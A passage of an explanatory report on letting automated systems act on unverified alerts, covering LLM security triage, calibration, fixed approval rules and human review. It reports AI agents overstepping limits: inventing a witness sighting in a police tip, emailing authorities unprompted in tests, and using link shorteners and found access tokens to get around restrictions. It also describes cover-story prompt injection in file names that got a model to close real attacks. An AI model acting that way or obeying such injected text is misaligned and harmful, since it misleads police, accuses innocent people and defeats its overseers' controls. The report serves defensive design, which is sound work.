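Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 helped very little. Over the day and a half, the daily rates amount to 24 actions at 0.8, three of them wrongful, and 21 at 0.95, two of them wrongful. The stricter threshold therefore prevented one wrongful action but also two justified ones. The model was at least 95% confident in the two remaining mistakes, so only a threshold close to certainty could have stopped them.

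### Why automation contained fewer attacks

The automatic policies lost attacks mainly by closing alerts rather than by isolating the wrong machines. Nobody looked at an alert again after a "benign" verdict closed it. The daily totals match Canale's results for the smaller of two Gemini models, which closed 31 of the 59 alerts it received about attacks. This left 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. At most 22 could still be contained, and the automatic policy contained 17 of them. The larger model, Gemini 4, did better but lost 12 of the 39.

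This suggests a policy that Canale did not test, in which the model may isolate a machine but not close an alert. People would then review about 60 alerts a day instead of 76. They would save much less time, but they would have a chance to catch the attacks that the model dismissed, and the model would still isolate machines quickly.

The comparison probably overstates how well human reviewers perform. Canale gave them realistic delays but reported no mistakes by them, and real analysts who read 76 alerts a day, 43% of them false, would make some. The two median times also cover different sets of attacks, so automation may have been faster partly because the attacks it contained were more obvious.

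A bigger limitation is that the simulated company faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. Suppose it faced one a week and innocent activity still caused two wrongful actions a day. The software would then isolate 14 innocent people or machines a week and contain an attack about once a month, so about 98% of its actions would be wrongful. The 12.5% figure therefore can't be applied to a real network. The simulated company also recorded everything its detectors needed, which few real companies do. When Canale ran the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detectors found the staged attacks only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

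### Thresholds and unreliable confidence

A security team should need less confidence to investigate an alert than to isolate a machine. Chowdhury and Tanvir used a 10-to-1 weighting of missed attacks to derive a 9% threshold for investigating. The table gives their results for both of their detection models.

| Alerts that analysts investigate | Simple model: missed attacks | Simple model: false alarms | Complex model: missed attacks | Complex model: false alarms |
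|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of 50% or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score of 70% or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score of 9% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The 70% rule represents analysts who trust a miscalibrated score and wait until it looks convincing. With the simple model, it led to 37% more missed attacks than the 50% rule. With the complex model, misses hardly changed, and the total loss fell slightly because there were fewer false alarms. The harm from combining miscalibration with a high cutoff therefore depends on the detector. The 9% rule cut the loss to about a sixth of the 50% rule's for the simple model and a fifteenth for the complex one. Chowdhury and Tanvir didn't test the 9% cutoff with raw scores, so they can't separate the effect of calibration from that of the lower cutoff.

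The same formula gives a higher threshold for isolation. The threshold is about 17% for a laptop if wrongly isolating it does a fifth as much harm as missing an intrusion, and 50% for a server if the two harms are equal. Microsoft says it isolates machines only on verdicts whose precision it keeps at 99%. A 99% threshold for each decision would make sense only if a wrongful isolation did 99 times as much harm as a missed intrusion, which is hard to believe for a laptop. A strict limit is more reasonable when analysts will review the remaining alerts within minutes. Microsoft does not say how many real attacks fall below its limit.

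Any such threshold is useful only if the stated confidence reflects how likely the alert is to be correct. Canale scored the two Gemini models' stated confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, so zero is perfect. The models scored 0.25 and 0.18, while always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Stated confidence was even less informative in the small models that Canale trained for the task, which gave 0.9 in every answer because every training example had contained that number.

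Training can also give a model a threshold that nobody chose. Canale trained a small model further with rewards: 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to a person, and 0 for sending a false alarm to a person. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing the alert earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 40%. With Chowdhury and Tanvir's costs, a person should see every alert with more than a 9% chance of being an attack. After this training, the model closed 57% to 86% of the alerts about types of attack it had not seen, up from 36%. The reward is a plausible but unproven cause, because making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large helped in only one of two runs.

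### Fixed rules that decide what needs approval

One solution is to prevent the language model from influencing the response. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way for schools and universities. Fixed rules set the severity of each alert based on the type of attack and how often it occurs.

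- **High risk:** the software may block the source at once, if current policy allows it.
- **Medium risk:** an administrator has to approve the block.
- **Low risk:** the source goes on a watchlist, and repeated activity can raise its level.

A language model explains the alert to the administrator, but it can't change the severity, the planned response or the firewall. The system checks a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again just before it acts, in case someone has added an address. These checks matter at a university, where blocking one address may disconnect a whole computer room. Administrators can reverse a block, and blocks can expire automatically. If the system crashes during an action and it's unclear whether the block took effect, the system holds the case for a person instead of trying again.

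The rules routed all 30 test alerts as intended. In a separate comparison, the rules and prewritten advice produced valid output in all 30 runs. Adding the language model reduced this to 18 of 30 and took about 38 seconds longer. The model was tiny by 2026 standards, so this result is weak evidence about better models. The tests used simulated alerts and checked only whether the system followed its rules, not whether the rules led to good decisions.

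In Canale's recommended design, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and a stronger model may close the others only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. In three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and the rules sent 102 of those to analysts. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, it missed four attacks. The system found 88% of the attacks of the types the rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of other types.

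### Attackers who set off the alarm on purpose

Aircraft sensors fail by accident, but an intruder can choose what the security software sees and use this to get an alert closed. Canale had a program write text into places an intruder controls, such as file names, and try again whenever the language model reviewing the alert still raised the alarm. Commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Cover stories worked more often, such as a file name claiming that engineers had authorized an urgent repair. Within eight tries, they got the smaller Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks it had not already dismissed. When fixed rules limited what the model could close, the share fell to 30%.

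An intruder can also provoke an organization into shutting down its own systems. An old version of this attack needs no AI. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the usernames can lock everyone out. CSO Online reports a more serious version by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Enriquez set up a test network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder using many of them, until Defender classified the activity as an attack with high confidence. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could use the network's central login system.

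A higher confidence threshold would not reliably prevent this, because the intruder can supply as much evidence as the software requires. In a sense, the software was right that someone was misusing the accounts, but the size of its response caused the harm. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, warns that attackers could use badly configured tools to lock out administrators and delay the defense. The evidence comes from one small laboratory network, and CSO Online mentions no real attack of this kind. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but advises customers to leave automatic response on, because even a few more minutes can give an intruder time to do serious damage.

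Three kinds of limit can reduce the damage without giving up the speed. The first is to exempt systems that an organization can't do without. Microsoft automatically isolates only workstations, and uses narrower blocks on critical machines that are meant to keep the business running. Customers can exempt other accounts and devices, but Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken the protection. An intruder who takes over an exempt account faces no automatic response. The safest account to exempt is an emergency administrator account that nobody uses day to day, since any login to it can alert a person immediately. The team can also use it to restore the other accounts.

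A cap limits how many actions the software can take in an hour. Boeing's original MCAS software limited each command but not the total, and automatic response without a cap has the same flaw. With a cap of three accounts an hour, disabling all 18 in Enriquez's test would have taken at least five hours, long enough for someone to notice. Two wrongful actions a day would rarely reach such a cap, but a real ransomware outbreak could require more actions than it allows within minutes. The software should then call a person who can approve the remaining actions together. Separate caps for laptops and administrator accounts would stop an intruder from using decoys to trigger all the actions allowed in an hour.

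Ending each isolation automatically after a set time limits how long a mistake lasts. With a four-hour limit, two mistaken isolations a day would interrupt at most eight hours of work. But an intruder's software may still be on the machine when it reconnects, so the system should remind an analyst to check it before the time runs out. A team with nobody on duty at night needs a longer limit.

Analysts also need to know what the software has done. In spring 2025, Enriquez saw Defender respond to a real attack in which an employee had typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realize these changes were automatic, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. A message naming the software, the alert and the time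 when each restriction would end could have prevented this mistake.

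## Keeping an AI agent's unverified claim from causing irreversible harm

Software that isolates hacked computers acts only within its owner's network. AI agents, which are language models that can use websites, email and other programs on their own, can form a suspicion and send it to anyone. On July 18, 2026, one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

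Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where police ask the public for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed a sighting near a street named on the page, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the site gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m.

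Anthropic's instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms, so the model had to judge whether a false witness statement was destructive. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may be true, but the police received only the text, which read like a witness's statement.

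The site's spam filter flagged the tip, so it never reached investigators. Neither the police nor Anthropic has explained why the filter flagged it. The empty contact fields may have contributed, but a real witness who fears the killer might leave them empty too. The police told reporters that they treat tips as leads and vet them (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*), so the tip might have done little harm even if it had got through. But vetting takes detectives' time, and an invented sighting could draw attention to an innocent person who lives on that street.

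Anthropic found the tip on September 28, more than ten weeks later, while reviewing old test records. It stopped the test that day but took another nine days to tell the police (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). Anthropic dates the notification one day later than the police do. The company said it told them as soon as it finished its technical review. The police had good reason to call the delay "unacceptable", because they didn't need to know why the model had sent the tip to set it aside.

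Anthropic added a validation step for future tests and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring catches such behavior. Its new tools blocked every case it had disclosed, but it already knew about those cases. The police have announced no change to their form. In a statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said technology companies are responsible for stopping their systems from sending false information.

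Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In these cases, Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which it processed. In another test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times, Claude submitted the form because it expected a confirmation page to follow. An agent that intends to stop before an irreversible step can still take that step if it misjudges which one it is.

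### When a model thinks it has found a crime

The Philadelphia model was performing an exercise, but a model can also accuse someone because the evidence it sees points to a crime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, describes this behavior. Testers placed the model in invented companies, gave it access to a command line and told it to "take initiative" or "act boldly". When it found serious wrongdoing, it often locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. In one scenario, a drug company was planning to falsify safety data from a clinical trial, and the model emailed the Food and Drug Administration a list of the evidence.

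Earlier models had done this too, though less readily. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* notes that other researchers reproduced the behavior in Claude and in other companies' models, but O'Reilly knew of no case outside research. The tests therefore show what models may do when someone encourages them to act boldly, but provide little evidence of how often they would do it in an ordinary office. Anthropic, quoted by BGR, advised caution with such instructions because an agent could make mistakes if users give it "incomplete or misleading information".

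Later tests gave more reason for caution. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one AI model tests others in simulated situations. Some of the tested models reported harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. They seem to have reacted to the familiar plot of a corporate cover-up, whether or not anyone would be hurt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, published the same month, also covers the model's safety when it works autonomously, but those tests did not prevent the Philadelphia tip nine months later.

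Developers have since told their models not to report people on their own initiative. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right after a model has exhausted other options. But Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out for now, because the model's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, also forbids models from acting as enforcers of law or morality.

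If a company's managers are committing fraud, an agent that may report only to them will never expose it. Anthropic, which has such a rule, acknowledges that it can fall short of what an exemplary professional would do. But fraud is rare among the documents an agent reads. If one task in 10,000 involves serious fraud, agents that report 90% of the frauds and 0.1% of the harmless tasks would make about 11 false accusations for each correct one. Anyone able to put forged documents in front of an agent could also use it to accuse a rival. A company can partly solve this problem by naming someone outside management, such as an ombudsman or the head of the board's audit committee, to whom the agent may always send its evidence, though a thoroughly corrupt company won't do so unless a regulator requires it.

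### Why the model's own confidence is a poor trigger

Letting an agent act only when it is, say, 95% sure is a good safeguard only if its confidence is calibrated, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 found large calibration errors. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun et al., 2025) tested five models on reasoning problems with known answers and found that all of them overestimated the chance that their answers were correct, by 20% to 60%. People who took the same kind of test were about as accurate as the better models but far less overconfident.

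Failing at a task didn't necessarily make models less overconfident. Cash and colleagues (2025) had models identify hand-drawn sketches. Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14. A person who did that badly would probably have noticed. Kaddour and colleagues (2026) asked programming agents to predict whether they would complete a task. Some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to test that on the specific decision the agent will make, as Canale did with security alerts.

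An agent can also misjudge its situation, and a confidence percentage attached to one claim won't reveal that error. Anthropic's *alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was working on the real internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to hesitate before sending a tip, even if its confidence in the tip's contents is well calibrated.

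If an agent must state 95% confidence before it can take an action, training that rewards finished tasks may teach it to inflate its stated confidence to 95%. Operators can still use that number to decide which alerts people read first, because a mistake there only changes the order. Before allowing an action with lasting effects, they need to know how many of the agent's earlier alerts of the same kind proved true. Even 300 checked alerts without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1%.

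### Putting the decision outside the model

An operator can decide in advance what an agent may do with an unverified claim, and enforce that decision somewhere the agent can't change it. The first step is to list the agent's possible actions and sort them by how each could be undone.

| Action | Example | How to undo it | What permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Read a stock record | Nothing to undo, unless private data leaks | A standing permission |
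| Ask inside the organization | Request a recount | Send a correction | A standing permission |
| Hold | Pause a payment for a day | Lift the hold | Fixed rules, with an expiry time |
| Tell an outsider | Send a tip to the police | A correction may come too late | Two people, after an independent check |
| Destroy | Delete the only copy of a file | Often impossible | Two people, after an independent check |

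People should sort the agent's possible actions into categories by the approval they need, and do so before an alert arrives, because the agent may sort them wrongly during one. Submitting a web form counts as telling an outsider, whatever the form contains. An action with several effects belongs in the strictest category that applies, so a hold that automatically notifies the police needs the same approval as a police report.

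Requiring approval for irreversible actions may interrupt only a small part of an agent's work. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of actions by agents running on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions.

The permission has to be held by a component that the agent cannot alter or persuade. An instruction such as "never email the police" depends on the model following it, but a mail server that blocks outside addresses works even if the model ignores the instruction. Blocking one tool is not enough if the agent can get the same result another way, and withholding a password doesn't help if the agent can find one. Some of Anthropic's agents, for example, used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that fetched web pages for them, and one found working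 access tokens in the settings file of a local government's map and used them to query its server.

The component should require evidence that something other than the model can check before it allows a severe action. An agent that reports a sighting should have to point to the record of it. In Philadelphia, a program or a person comparing the tip with the web page would have found no description for anyone to match. The check must use the original records, because the agent's summary would repeat its mistake, as could have happened with the AI-written report about the Chinese ship.

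A delay gives people a chance to cancel an approved action. Gmail, for example, can hold a message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. The delay has to be long enough for somebody to review the action, so 30 seconds may be enough for a typing mistake but not for an accusation. Holding the Philadelphia tip for a day would not have helped, because Anthropic didn't examine the records for ten weeks. The delay must come with a message to a named person who is on duty.

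The gravest actions need a second person who examines the evidence separately. The designer also has to decide what happens when nobody responds to a request for approval. For an accusation, the safe default is usually to leave the message unsent and let any temporary hold expire, and silence must never count as approval. The default would be different for an agent monitoring someone who has stopped breathing, as it is for a chemical plant's emergency cooling, because doing nothing could be fatal.

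### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to compare the painkillers that nurses take from a locked cabinet with the doses that patients receive. At 2 a.m. the agent reports a 95% chance that a nurse is stealing morphine. The hospital has checked 2,000 similar alerts, and 200 of them, or 10%, were real thefts. The rest had innocent explanations, such as a broken vial or a dose that someone recorded late. The gate, the separate component that controls permissions, therefore uses 10% instead of the agent's 95%.

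The mild response is to require a witness whenever the nurse opens the cabinet. This does 1 unit of harm if the nurse is innocent and prevents 19 if the theft is real, so it is justified when the probability of theft is above 5%. Compared with requiring a witness, reporting the nurse to the police does 40 more units of harm if the nurse is innocent and prevents 10 more if the theft is real, so its threshold is 80%. A pharmacist's count of the cabinet confirms 90% of real thefts and wrongly confirms 3% of innocent discrepancies. An investigator who interviews patients and staff confirms 80% of the remaining thefts and wrongly confirms 10% of the remaining innocent cases.

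| Evidence | Real thefts | Innocent cases | Confidence | Witness (above 5%) | Police report (above 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's alert | 200 | 1,800 | 10% | Yes | No |
| The count confirms it | 180 | 54 | 77% | Yes | No |
| The investigator also confirms it | 144 | 5 | 96% | Yes | Yes |

The gate can impose the witness rule immediately, without waking anyone, and sets it to expire at 10 a.m. It also sends the pharmacist on duty a request for a count. If nobody has counted by 10 a.m., the alert goes to the head of the pharmacy, and the rule lapses unless that person renews it. The alert does not become a police report in either case. If the count finds nothing wrong, confidence falls to about 1%, and the gate lifts the rule early.

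If both checks support the alert, two managers read the evidence separately. The gate then holds the report for an hour and sends both managers, the pharmacist and the investigator instructions for stopping it. By the end of the hour, the nurse may have explained where the morphine went, or a colleague may have found the missing vials.

If the agent had been allowed to report to the police whenever it felt 95% sure, and it felt that sure in every case, it would have reported 1,800 innocent nurses along with the 200 thieves. The two checks reduce the wrongful reports to about five but leave 56 real thefts unreported. That loss is substantial, but the witness rule limits it at first, and the hospital can keep watching the cabinet in cases where the checks disagreed.

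These figures hold only if the investigator does more than agree with the agent's summary. Otherwise confidence stays at 77%, which is too low for a police report.

### Whether people check what they approve

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The important figure is the share of harmful requests that users approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

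Users also review fewer requests one by one as they gain experience. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have let the agent work and stepped in when something looked wrong. That suits programming, where people can usually reverse an edit, but it is too late to interrupt an agent once it has emailed the police.

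In a 1999 experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer that warned them of problems. When the computer missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

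Wrong suggestions from a machine can also mislead experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists could see the whole image, so giving a reviewer the evidence is not enough to prevent these errors if the machine's answer comes with it. In the study by Sun and colleagues, advice from a language model made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence.

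A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. When Skitka and colleagues repeated their experiment in 2000 with two-person crews, the crews missed as many problems and followed as many wrong recommendations as people working alone. Participants who were trained to watch for automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many problems.

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this and similar designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an organization that lets reviewers choose their own software may end up with weaker checks.

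Another option is to ask people for approval less often. Someone who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If only the 0.8% that are irreversible need approval, the reviewer gets about three a day and can spend an hour or more on each. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut its permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. The sandbox lets the agent work without affecting files outside it or reaching unapproved websites.

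A second model can examine the requests that people no longer read. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses one that sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a command. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The check is useful for routine work, but it misses too many cases to be the only barrier before an irreversible action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company built a similar monitor for risky training environments and had to adapt it so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

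Organizations can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by planting false requests among real ones. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. A hospital could occasionally send its managers a fabricated theft report that has an obvious flaw and names no real nurse, then record how many managers approve it. Reviewers also need enough time to refuse requests and no penalty for refusing, because otherwise a manager who has to clear the queue by noon will learn to approve everything.

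### Laws against acting on a bare match

Face recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database and returns the closest matches, which may all be the wrong person. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act already prohibits organizations from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

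The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually at a distance, by their face, voice, gait or similar features. It doesn't cover a phone or passport gate that only confirms people are who they claim to be, and it wouldn't apply to software that looks for guns. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are the areas where a mistake can lead to detention, so the exception could remove much of the protection. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027.

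Other parts of the Act narrow that gap. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from live police face recognition in public places. Article 26 sets a similar limit for searches of recorded footage. Both articles require something besides the match, though neither requires two people to confirm it.

How much Article 14(5) achieves will depend on how "separately" is applied. The Act's preamble allows the system to log the two verifications automatically, and one of the two people may be its operator. If two officials glanced at the same suggested match and clicked "confirm", the record would look compliant, but the experiments with crews suggest that they would often make the same mistake. The check would be better if each official compared the images before seeing the software's ranking, although both would still depend on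 the same picture.

Detroit's rules address that weakness. In January 2020 the city's police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he did not commit. Software had matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image from the shop's security camera, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video had then picked him out of a set of six photos. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after face recognition software matched her photo and the victim picked her from a photo lineup. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

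In both cases a person had confirmed the match, but the confirmation was weak because the software searches for people who resemble the suspect. A witness who then sees the closest match among five less similar faces is likely to choose it, even if it is the wrong person. Because the software's mistake causes the witness's mistake, the witness's choice is not an independent check on the match.

The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. Before they put someone in a lineup, they also need independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime, such as a phone record that places the person at the scene or stolen goods in the person's home. The settlement requires training on the technology's errors and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police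 used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

Detroit's rule is stricter than Article 14(5) in one respect, because two careful officers comparing the same poor image wouldn't satisfy it. It will sometimes delay the arrest of a guilty person when the image is all the police have. That delay is acceptable if the software is as unreliable as James Craig, then the city's police chief, suggested in 2020, when he estimated that, used by itself, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time. His figure was an impression rather than a measurement, but if the true rate is anywhere near it, a match alone is enough reason to investigate someone and far from enough to arrest them.
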